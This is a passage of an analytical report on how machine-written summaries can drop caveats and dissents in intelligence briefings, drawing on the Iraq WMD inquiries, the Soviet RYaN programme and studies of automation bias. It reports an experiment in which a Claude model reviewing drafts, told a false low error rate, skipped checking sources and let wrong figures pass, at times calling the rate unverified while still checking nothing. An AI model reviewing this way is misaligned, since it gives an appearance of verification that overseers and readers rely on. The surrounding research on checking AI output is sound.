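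Belem and colleagues suggest having a second program reject any rewrite that changes the certainty of a judgement, but they didn't test this. A simpler check is possible for intelligence reports, because the directive allows only 14 expressions of likelihood and software can search for all of them. The same check wouldn't work for scientific writing, because scientists hedge in hundreds of ways and no list would cover them all.

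With such a lock, the analyst might mark "unlikely (20 to 45%)", "confidence is low" and the dissent's "likely" before the report goes out. The model would write the summary, and an ordinary program would then check that each marked expression still appears word for word. If one is missing, or if the summary uses an expression from the scale that the report didn't use, the program would reject the draft and have the model write another. After two or three failures, it would insert the analyst's original sentence. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on intelligence text, so its value has to be judged by reasoning about which errors it could and couldn't catch.

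It would stop "The units are not preparing for use", because "unlikely" has gone. It would also stop a change to "very unlikely", provided the program looks for whole expressions and not just for the letters. But a lock that checks only the words would let others through:

| Machine draft | Why the lock passes it | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| "An attack is unlikely (20 to 45%)" | The expression is intact | The analysts estimated preparation, not attack |
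| "It is not unlikely (20 to 45%) that they are preparing" | The expression is intact | "Not" reverses the judgement |
| "The units most likely left for an exercise" | It contains the dissent's word "likely" | No analyst made this claim, and the dissent has gone |

A better lock would protect the claim as well as the word, so that "unlikely" has to stay next to "to be preparing for use". But that would protect most of the sentence, so the program might as well copy the whole sentence. A sensible compromise would be to copy the key judgement and the dissent, and let the model write the less delicate text around them with a lock applied.

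The lock also works only if the source report uses the scale. An embassy may report that preparation "cannot be excluded", and an allied service may have its own scale that uses the same words for different probability ranges. Software can copy those phrases, but translating them into the directive's terms requires a judgement that an analyst should make.

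## What is lost when a summary is summarised again

Locking the analyst's words protects them through one rewrite, but a report on its way to a minister may go through four or five, and each writer usually works from the previous writer's text. In *Organizations*, a study of decision-making in large organisations first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) use the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when one office draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next office can't inspect the evidence, so it has to accept or reject the conclusion as it stands. If it accepts the conclusion, it then uses it as evidence for a conclusion of its own.

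In the invented report, the interpreter knows that cloud hid the garrison for 36 hours, and may also know that the last clear image was poor. The analyst reduces this to "confidence is low". An aide with room for fifteen words then writes "probably an exercise", and people who read only the aide's version can't tell how weak the evidence was.

Staffs exist partly to leave out detail, since a minister who had to weigh every image would have little time to decide anything. This becomes a problem when the decision depends on the missing detail. Official inquiries and declassified records document two such cases, both from long before language models.

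### The American estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies produced a classified National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons, which Congress had requested, and a white paper on the same subject for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its July 2004 report, and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* prints some of the passages side by side.

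| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", probably including the same four |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
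| Drone aircraft | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", with a footnote in which the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | No footnote |
| Biological weapons | Delivery by bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, plus "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

A program that checked only for the word "probably" would have found no error in the second row, although the word applies to a minimum of 100 tons in the estimate and to "a few hundred" in the white paper. In the first row, the white paper is more certain than the estimate that Iraq was making agents, but less certain about which ones.

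Officials told the committee's staff that they had cut phrases such as "we assess" for purely stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government and not just the agencies. A careful copy-editor could easily have made the same change without noticing that it made a judgement read as a fact.

The missing footnote mattered more because the Air Force's intelligence arm was mainly responsible for technical analysis of drones. President Bush cited the drones in a televised speech that October, and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited them at the United Nations in February 2003. People who had read only the white paper could not have known that the specialists disagreed.

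Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, pointed out that these changes all made Iraq look more dangerous. Lack of space doesn't explain them, since one added a threat to the American homeland. The White House's National Security Council had requested a white paper in May 2002. According to Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, a draft existed in July, two months before Congress asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. Officials later merged the draft with the estimate, so some of the missing caveats may never have been in the white paper.

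Restoring every caveat would not have made the white paper accurate. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found that the key judgements of the classified estimate already overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. The committee established that the public got a false impression of what the agencies believed. Comparing the two texts can't show whether a better white paper would have changed the decision to invade.

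### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, three weeks after Prime Minister Tony Blair commissioned it. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, took responsibility for the text. In *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Butler, Chilcot and colleagues (2004) compared the dossier with the JIC's secret assessments and with the intelligence reports behind them.

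In March 2002, the JIC had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy", and on 9 September it wrote that intelligence "remains limited". Both warnings appeared in the body of the assessments but not in the key judgements on the front page. The dossier replaced them with a statement that intelligence could not reveal everything but gave "a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities". Blair then told the House of Commons that the picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

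The drafters tried hard to keep each statement within the JIC's judgements, and Butler and colleagues found that they had largely succeeded. Most of the dossier would therefore have passed a claim-by-claim check. Butler and colleagues still considered the loss of the warnings a serious weakness, because readers could infer that the intelligence behind the claims was firmer than it was.

The wording on mobile biological laboratories changed step by step. A single source had described them in reports that reached London through an allied service, and the JIC noted that nobody had corroborated these. A second informant then reported something similar:

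| Stage in September 2002 | Wording |
|---|---|
| The second informant | Mobile fermentation systems, allegedly for making a protein supplement. He suspected another purpose but did not connect them with biological warfare |
| JIC assessment | The systems "could produce BW agent" (BW stands for biological warfare) |
| Dossier, summary | "mobile laboratories for military use, corroborating earlier reports" |
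| Dossier, main text | Recent intelligence "confirms" that the military has developed mobile facilities |
| Blair in the Commons | "Present intelligence confirms that it has now got such facilities" |

Small changes from one version to the next add up to a large difference between the first and the last. Butler and colleagues say that the second informant provided only "a degree of corroboration". Investigators never found the facilities that the first source had described.

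The claim that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order lost a different kind of information. The original intelligence report gave an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45 for moving munitions into place. The JIC's staff had concluded that these times were for moving battlefield munitions from forward stores to nearby units, which would not surprise any military expert. They left that conclusion out of both the assessment and the dossier, and some newspapers took the claim to cover ballistic missiles. Blair said he learned only after the war that the claim should have referred to battlefield weapons.

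Butler and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had knowingly embellished the intelligence, but found that the government wanted a document for its advocacy, which strained the JIC's neutrality. According to a British Academy article, Lord Hutton's earlier inquiry had considered it possible that the Prime Minister's press staff "subconsciously influenced" the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett.

*Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes Scarlett's evidence that after Butler's review, the front page of every assessment carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, next to the key judgements. An aide who reads only the front page will now see the doubts, but does not have to pass them on.

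### Warning signs that the officers doubted

In May 1981, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, launched a programme to detect preparations for a surprise Western nuclear attack. Its name, RYaN, comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". On 17 February 1983, according to a declassified CIA article, Moscow ordered stations already on alert to have all their operational staff keep a permanent watch. Officers had to observe indicators including evacuation sites, the movements of senior officials and blood bank stocks.

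*Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, 2014), a Wilson Center collection of East German records with commentary, describes how KGB officers had to report alarming signs even if they doubted them. The reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this a vicious circle. Suppose an officer found that a hospital was collecting more blood and attributed the increase to a donor campaign. If the report included the increase but not the campaign, an analyst in Moscow would count one more warning sign.

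A percentage could also hide doubts. In 1986, the East German service reported that it had covered 226 of its 292 indicators, or 77%, "albeit in varying degrees". Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the collection's commentators, notes that it isn't clear what this meant, or whether the results pointed to war or peace. Neither service seems to have ranked or weighted the indicators.

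The KGB knew about some of these problems. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, Wolf (1984), who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, records a Soviet general's warning that many Western measures could deceive the observers. An officer who has the full list of indicators knows which answers Moscow is looking for. According to Wolf's note, the KGB withheld that list from its operational units, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language".

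The most dangerous moment came in November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Gordievsky wrote that Moscow then told its stations of a non-existent alert at American bases, and implied that one of several explanations was a countdown to a first strike. No RYaN report from that month is available, so historians can't tell what the stations had written or which doubts they had included. They therefore can't compare an original with its summary, as the inquiries could for Iraq.

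Researchers also disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. In the conclusion of the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), headed "The War Scare Was for Real", Fischer argued that genuine fear explained the scare better than disinformation did. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, concludes that it was both. By 2014, Fischer thought he and others had relied too heavily on Gordievsky's accounts. The new records include a 1981 conversation in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, remembered RYaN mostly as regular reports that no country planned to attack in the next few days.

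If Bakatin was right, many stations were sending reassuring reports, and the vicious circle explains at most part of what happened. A CrimeReads article on Gordievsky likens Andropov to Blair and Bush, whose intelligence services also confirmed what their leaders already believed. The comparison fits the orders to the stations better than it fits the leaders' private views.

### What a machine changes

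These cases show that crisis briefings lost caveats before language models were involved. Experienced people dropped a dissent, presented assessments as facts and let "a degree of corroboration" become "confirms". Political demand caused some of these losses, and a model has no policy of its own to defend. Given a form with a line for dissent, a model might even have kept the Air Force's footnote. A fair test of a model therefore has to compare its summaries with those produced by offices like these.

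Language models could make the loss of caveats more frequent. The white paper and the dossier were exceptional documents, and committees later went through them line by line. Models would summarise routine traffic. If 200 desks each read 30 machine summaries a day and 2% of these lost an important caveat, there would be 120 such summaries a day, and no committee would review them. These numbers are made up, and human summaries might be no more reliable, but people write fewer of them, which limits the total.

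Faster summarising removes the pauses in which someone might object. Even the three weeks spent on the dossier left too little time. A series of language models could take a report from the watch officer's log to the minister's briefing in minutes, before the analyst has read the log. Speed would also help with corrections. In July 2003, ten months after the dossier came out, the British Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) withdrew a report that had reassured the drafters. An office that had recorded which reports went into which summaries could redo every summary that used the withdrawn report the same afternoon.

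Different offices also have different habits, so one may keep a dissent that another drops, and a reader who sees both versions can ask why they differ. If all the offices use the same model with the same instruction, they may all drop it. The American changes in 2002 ran in one direction because of what people wanted, but a shared model could cause a similar slant without anyone intending it. But an agency can test one model and correct its instruction more easily than it can change the habits of 200 desks.

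The Iraq inquiries give mixed evidence on the value of an author who remembers the doubt. Members of the JIC's staff could still explain what they had taken the 45-minute report to mean, though they had not written it down. Nobody can recover an unwritten judgement from a model, because it composes any explanation afresh when asked. In the American case, however, the director of central intelligence and the official who oversaw the estimate couldn't say who had added the words about the homeland. A log of every draft and instruction would have shown who did.

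Remembering the original assessments didn't prevent the damage in London either. Some of the dossier's drafters had written the secret assessments and knew about the gaps in the intelligence, but they still left readers with the wrong impression.

Political demand for firmer wording and the use of language models could also make each other worse. An analyst who is asked for firmer wording can refuse, complain or write a dissent. With a model, an official can ask for a "clearer" version ten times and keep the firmest one. The model may refuse to invent evidence, but there is much less reason for it to refuse to delete "we assess".

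### Counting one report twice

Repeated summaries can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose that, before the missile units move, analysts put the chance that the state is preparing to use its missiles at 10%. A report of the movement then arrives. They judge that such a report would be four times as likely if the state were preparing as it would be otherwise. That ratio of 4 is called the likelihood ratio, and it changes the odds by a simple rule:

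> New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The report multiplies those odds by 4, which makes them 4 to 9, or about 31%. If two offices summarise the report and a reader mistakes the summaries for two independent reports, the reader multiplies by 4 a second time and gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, although nothing more has happened at the garrison.

| Summaries of the same report, counted as independent | Odds | Probability | Word on the American scale |
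|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% | Very unlikely |
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% | Unlikely |
| Two | 16 to 9 | 64% | Likely |
| Three | 64 to 9 | 88% | Very likely |

The second summary of the invented report leaves the reader with the dissenting agency's word instead of the majority's. A third summary would justify waking the head of government.

The correct likelihood ratio for the second summary depends on what it adds to the first. A pure copy would turn up whether or not the state was preparing, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%. If the second office had also seen an intercept that was 1.5 times as likely when the state is preparing as when it isn't, the odds would rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Few officials do this calculation, but most people will feel surer after reading the same thing in two places.

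To avoid the mistake, a reader needs to know where each statement came from. Butler and colleagues found that two SIS sources had supplied about two-thirds of the human intelligence reports in circulation in 2002 on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and their concealment. A reader who counted reports rather than sources would have thought the evidence was broader than it was. Under a rule described in Wolf's note, evaluators had to "neutralize" raw intelligence before it reached RYaN's analysts, so that nobody could identify the source. This protected agents, but it would have made counting sources nearly impossible, and two accounts from one agent could look like accounts from two.

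Missing labels can also cause the opposite error. An analyst who wrongly assumes that two independent reports share a source will stay at 31% when the evidence supports 64%.

Language models make double counting easier because they reword what they summarise. If an officer copies a sentence from a cable, the next reader may recognise it, but a model might turn "two mobile missile units left garrison on Tuesday" into "road-mobile launchers have departed their base" for one ministry and "missile forces dispersed early this week" for another. The two versions share hardly any words. If both go into a database and a third office searches it, that office's model may well write that "multiple reports indicate" a dispersal. Dates and issuers would reveal the duplication, but machine-written situation reports tended to lack such details.

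Offices that use the same model may also end up with the same misreadings. If two ministries' summaries contain the same mistake, each ministry may take the other's summary as confirmation.

The mobile laboratories are a related case with a different error. The second informant was a different person, so counting him separately was correct, but the drafters gave him too much weight. Military fermenters that can make animal feed are only modest evidence for a weapons programme, even if the informant had his suspicions, and "confirms" suggests a much higher likelihood ratio than the evidence supports.

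### Working from the original report

The obvious remedy is for every writer in the chain to summarise the original report instead of the previous summary. Suppose that each rewrite has a 15% chance of damaging a judgement. The chance of damage after three successive rewrites is 39% (1 − 0.85³), compared with 15% for any summary written directly from the original. The benefit may be smaller for some texts, because in the experiment with five successive paraphrases, most of the change in scientific findings came in the first round.

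The history of RYaN provides a small demonstration of what a look at the original can catch. Wolf's note has one passage on staffing, and the commentators in the 2014 collection each retell it:

| Text | Staffing of RYaN |
|---|---|
| Wolf's note, 1984 | 300 positions "earmarked" across the KGB, 50 of them "reserved for now" for a new division |
| The collection's introduction | Hundreds of officers "were assigned" to the programme |
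| Jones's commentary | The division "was composed of 50 KGB officers" |
| Fischer's commentary | 300 positions for the division itself, 50 of them filled |

Unless the commentators had other records, all three retellings present a plan as a fact, and Fischer's also gives the division all 300 positions. Jones quotes a remark about failed computer projects as Wolf's snide comment on Soviet technology, but in the note it appears among the Soviet general's own suggestions. The commentators are specialists who had plenty of time and didn't have to please a minister. Mistaking a plan for a fact does no harm when the subject is the size of a KGB division forty years ago, but in a crisis the same mistake could turn "plans to disperse its missiles" into "has dispersed its missiles".

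Language models have an advantage over human staff in checking the originals. An aide who has an hour to condense a dozen assessments into a page can't reread all the reports behind them, but a model can process those reports in minutes, provided the office can supply them, and link each sentence on the page to its source passage. Used this way, models might reduce uncertainty absorption below the level human chains have achieved. None of the studies of machine summaries described so far compares the two arrangements on intelligence reports.

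An original report can also mislead without the later analysis. The 45-minute report was vague, and the staff's judgement that it meant battlefield munitions made it harmless. A model given only that report might well repeat the number and let the reader imagine missiles. The writer therefore needs both the source report and the agencies' agreed judgement of it, and the summary should show which statements come from each.

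Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because the aide who writes the minister's page may not have permission to see the raw report. A code number for each source would solve part of the problem by letting a reader or a program trace two summaries to the same agent without revealing who the agent is. It would also help an office find every text that depends on a source who turns out to be unreliable.

No filing system would have removed the political demand of 2002. The people who prepared the white paper had the classified estimate, and the dossier's drafters had the JIC's assessments. Access to the originals helps a writer who wants to be accurate and an inquiry afterwards, but someone in the office has to insist on keeping the caveat.

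Sometimes the original is itself a summary. London's reports on the mobile laboratories came from an allied service, and SIS couldn't question the source until after the war. It then emerged that the reports had an important technical detail wrong. The laboratories would in fact have produced a slurry that did not keep well, so they were unsuitable for building up stocks. Had the reports included this, the main reason to believe that Iraq held recently made biological agent would have disappeared. Readers in London could not have found the correct detail by rereading the reports. A note on the first page that SIS had never spoken to the source would at least have shown them that their evidence came only from the allied service's reports.

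## How an editor finds an error, and what a deadline takes away

An editor, such as the aide who fits a report onto the official's page, is usually the last person who can notice an error introduced on the report's way up. Suppose this editor has a model's draft on one screen, the source reports on another, and five minutes before the deadline.

Editing takes five steps. The editor reads the draft, doubts a statement, finds the source passage, compares the two and corrects the draft. The steps go very differently for two errors in a draft of the invented report:

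| Step | The draft has "moved to launch positions" | The draft leaves out the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | The phrase is on the screen | There is nothing to read |
| Doubt it | How could anyone know, with cloud over the site? | Only an editor who expects a dissent will wonder where it is |
| Find the passage | Look for a destination | Read the report to the end |
| Compare | The report gives no destination | The report has a sentence that the draft lacks |
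| Correct | Restore "left garrison" | Add the sentence and cut something else |

The invented destination gives the editor a specific claim to doubt and to look for in the reports. Confirming that it was invented can still take a while, because the editor has to check that no other report in the pile mentions launch positions.

When a machine's draft leaves out a dissent, nothing in the text makes an editor suspect the omission. The editor can find it only by reading the sources or already knowing them. People who write a summary themselves learn what it should contain because they have to read the sources first. Editing a machine's draft lets them skip that reading, and part of the time they save is time in which they would have learned about the dissent.

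### How long a search takes

Bernard Koopman, an American mathematician, worked out a simple formula for searches in *Search and Screening* (1946), a report for the US Navy. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to the checking of AI drafts. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

> 1 − e^(−V/k)

Here k is the mean time to find the error, and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that the editor is as likely to find the error in the tenth minute as in the first.

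| Time spent checking | Chance of finding an invented statement (k = 5) | Chance of finding an omission (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 95% | 53% |
| 60 minutes | Almost 100% | 95% |

Both values of k are illustrative. Lijo uses 5 minutes as an example, and the 20 minutes for omissions is a guess that they take four times as long to find. If the guess is roughly right, an editor whose time is cut from 15 minutes to 5 will miss 37% of the invented statements instead of 5%, and 78% of the omissions instead of 47%. The deadline weakens the search for invented statements more, because the editor would have missed nearly half the omissions anyway.

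### When a better model doesn't mean fewer errors

Lijo then works out how long an editor should check. Let c be the cost of an error that gets through, in minutes of later work, and R the minutes needed to repair an error that the editor finds. In one more minute of checking, the editor has roughly a 1 in k chance of finding an error that is still there, which saves c − R minutes. Another minute is worth spending as long as the expected saving is more than a minute. The editor should therefore stop when:

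> Chance that the draft still contains an error = k ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, k is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, or ten hours. The editor should stop when the risk is down to 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. The model's error rate doesn't appear in this formula, so with a better model the editor reaches 0.85% and stops sooner, but just as many faulty drafts go out.

The last column of this table adds a deadline that Lijo's example doesn't have:

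| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Faulty drafts that go out | Faulty drafts that go out with a two-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% | 20% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 6.7% |
| 1% | Under 1 minute | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A better model therefore shortens the review without reducing escaped errors (those still in the draft afterward) only if the editor knows the model's true error rate, the editor can choose how long to check, and that rate is above the stopping point of 0.85%. Below that point, checking is no longer worthwhile, so any improvement in the model directly reduces the errors that reach the reader.

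Under a crisis deadline, an editor can't choose how long to spend checking a draft. An editor with two minutes finds a third of the errors, whichever model wrote the draft, so if a model makes a third as many errors, a third as many remain after editing. By this reasoning, model quality matters most to the offices with the least time to check.

Ten hours of later work is also a poor measure of the harm an error could do in a nuclear crisis. If c is 6,000 minutes, the editor should keep checking until the risk is 0.08%. With a model that makes errors in 10% of its drafts, that takes about 24 minutes per draft, which is more time than an aide with a dozen reports and an hour can give each one.

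Lijo's other assumptions are also strong: a draft contains at most one error that matters, corrections never introduce new ones, and the editor never wastes time on a correct sentence. When Lijo tried other search curves, the share of errors that escaped was no longer constant. People may also become worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. Lijo cites research on visual search in which people often missed rare targets. If this applies to drafts, k would rise as models improve.

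### Misplaced trust

Another of Lijo's results depends less on these details. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its drafts, but the editor believes the rate is 1%. With the example values, this editor checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of the drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Anyone timing the office would record a saving of about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors create more later work than that, for a net loss of about 34 minutes per draft. Whatever the search curve, an editor who underestimates the error rate finishes sooner and misses more errors, because they have less reason to look for them.

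The opposite mistake does much less harm. An editor who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft. Those figures give every minute of the editor's night the same value, but a minute may be far more valuable in the last 15 minutes before a decision.

An office can easily trust a model too much without anyone being careless, because most people would probably check less carefully after twenty good briefings. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of a model's drafts contain an error, someone would have to check 352 of them and find no errors.

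Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. One Claude model checked short financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief had nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the correct ones in company filings. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through in 40 reviews. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure.

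An added instruction to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly helped, since 17.5% of the briefs still kept a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews done with this instruction, the reviewer called the rate unverified but didn't check anything.

Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Of the five steps, comparing and correcting worked, and the failures came from not looking. We can't assume the same of a tired officer, who may look at the right passage and still miss the difference. The reviewer's instructions also stated how much each look-up and each escaped error would count against it, so its decisions about when to look were partly calculated from those values.

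Lijo's evidence about people comes from an experiment with management consultants on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without the model took about 38 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Two groups with the model took 26 and 31 minutes, and 60% and 71% got it right. Misplaced trust would produce this pattern, but so would not caring much about the outcome, and Lijo acknowledges that the published data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

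### Do hurried people trust machines more?

A deadline leaves less time for checking. It may also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but the evidence on this effect is mixed.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI system whose predictions were good for about half the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted how often specialists who had been right alone about whether the percentage was above 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, followed the AI to a wrong answer. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it,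 or about 7% each.

The countdown increased the weight that the specialists gave to the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). When wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the final estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but each group had only 19 such cases, too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably.

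The AI also made the specialists more accurate overall. When they worked against the countdown, their average error was 15.3 points without the AI and 12.2 points with it.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from the same research group, also reports greater dependence on AI advice under time pressure, but it may come from the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Time pressure increased over-reliance only marginally. Some studies found the opposite effect. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people relied less on automation when time was critical, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely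 to give up their first answer for the AI's.

*Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence that time pressure raises reliance "robust". Its test of a new reliance measure depends on that effect being real, because it checks whether 20 people given one hour for a programming task score higher than 20 given four. One of the studies it cites in support is earlier work by Rosbach, who describes the findings as mixed, which seems more accurate.

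Part of the disagreement may come from which option takes less effort. When people answer first and see the advice afterwards, it is quickest to keep their own answer, so a deadline may protect them from bad advice. An editor sees the machine's draft first, and it is quickest to approve it, so a deadline may have the opposite effect. If this is right, experiments in which people answer first will underestimate how much a deadline harms editing.

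### Soldiers and civilians

Some evidence comes from a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

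The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Switching was about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds, but the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Those rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten and also hid more of the aircraft, and it is sensible to ask for a second opinion when an identifying feature isn't visible.

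Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

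Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this gap in accuracy. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in those three years many people learned what chatbots get wrong.

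The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that too little trust was more common than too much. That figure is probably inflated. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so many of those counted as rejecting correct advice may already have had the right answer.

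The results come from cadets working with wing shapes, so they may not apply to staff officers working with text. They are still a reason not to assume that military personnel will do whatever a machine recommends.

### Reading and writing against the clock

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a briefing office's work. The 393 participants received a set of documents that differed in relevance and trustworthiness and sometimes conflicted, and had to write an essay justifying a decision on a local civic question. Each had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a language model for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

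With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who started alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of those who started alone and did little for the others. The groups' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed, so an office can't rely on its staff to notice the problem.

With 30 minutes, people who had the model from the start also remembered less of the documents. An editor who doesn't remember a dissent can't notice that the draft omits it. Zhi and colleagues didn't test the correction of finished drafts, but their results suggest that an aide with ten minutes may do best to start from the machine's draft, while one with a morning should read the main source reports before opening it.

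In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions with higher stakes. They also followed wrong AI advice slightly more often, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Longer deliberation itself was associated with more rejection of both wrong and correct advice. Telling staff that a decision is important may therefore slow their checking without improving it.

An article in the CIA's journal raised the same concern in June 2026. It argued that analysts under time pressure or a heavy workload may accept AI-generated content uncritically, and that their role shifts from making sense of the evidence to judging a machine's interpretation of it. The article gives the opinion of someone who knows the work, but no measurements of analysts. The experiments support the weaker claim that hurried people sometimes give a machine's advice more weight, though the pathologists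 still gave their own judgement about half the weight under a ten-second limit.

The article recommends marking which parts of a product came from AI and recording the prompts. The marks would at least show an editor in a hurry which sentences no analyst had written.

### Making errors quicker to find

An office can't usually move the deadline, but it may be able to shorten each check, for example by linking each claim in the draft to the passage it came from. Suppose a draft has 20 claims, and an editor needs a minute to find each passage in a pile of reports and 15 seconds to compare it with the draft. Checking everything takes 25 minutes without links and five minutes with them. If one claim is wrong and the editor goes down the list, finding it takes about 13 minutes on average without links and less than three with them. These timings are made up, but finding the passages is the slow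 part in any large pile.

Going down a list also has the advantage that an editor can finish it, whereas the chance of detection in Koopman's formula never reaches 100%. Lijo's reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, when it had checked every line.

Lijo predicts that making drafts easier to check, for example by giving sources, will reduce both the errors that get past review and the total time spent, but says this is untested. The prediction also depends on editors opening the links. Lijo's AI reviewer had something very like a link for every figure, but usually used none of them when it believed the draft was reliable. A page full of links may lead editors to believe a draft is reliable, because a sentence with a source attached looks as if someone has checked it.

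Better tools can leave the reader with more errors if they lead the editor to stop checking sooner. With k = 5, an editor who checks for 12 minutes finds 91% of errors. If links reduce k to 1 but the editor feels safe enough to stop after one minute, the editor finds only 63%. The experiments described here don't show whether an aide with five minutes left would open the links, or which ones. Software could easily record this, so an office that introduces links should find out before relying on them.

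Checking a claim is somewhat easier if the software shows the source passage beside it, without the editor having to click a link. The editor still has to read the passage, because it can be real and not support the claim. For example, "The units most likely left for an exercise" could link to a sentence about the exercise announced in May, and an editor who saw "exercise" in both places might accept the claim.

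Links from the draft to the source don't help an editor find omissions, because a sentence missing from the draft has no link. Software that linked the source to the draft might help, by displaying the source report and shading every sentence the draft had used. The dissent would then stand out as unshaded. Most sentences in a long report would be unshaded, so the software would also have to rank the unshaded ones by importance, as the program that searched hospital records for likely omissions did.

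Shorter drafts are also quicker to check. If halving the number of claims halves k from 5 minutes to 2.5, an editor will find 86% of invented statements in five minutes instead of 63%. But every claim the model cuts to shorten the draft is a possible omission. If k is 20 minutes for omissions, which is a guess, the editor would find only 22% of the important ones in the same five minutes. A short draft suits a hurried editor only if someone who has read the sources has chosen what to leave out.

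## Experiments on people correcting machine-written drafts

In the experiment closest to a briefing office's work, doctors corrected machine-written replies to patients, and about two-thirds of the faulty drafts that researchers had planted went out uncorrected. In another study, professional transcriptionists who could compare the draft with a recording left only about 9% of the serious errors. The share of errors that reviewers miss therefore depends heavily on what they can compare the draft with and whether they actually compare it.

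Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals already use machine drafts and researchers can check them against a patient's record.

### Four faulty replies among eighteen

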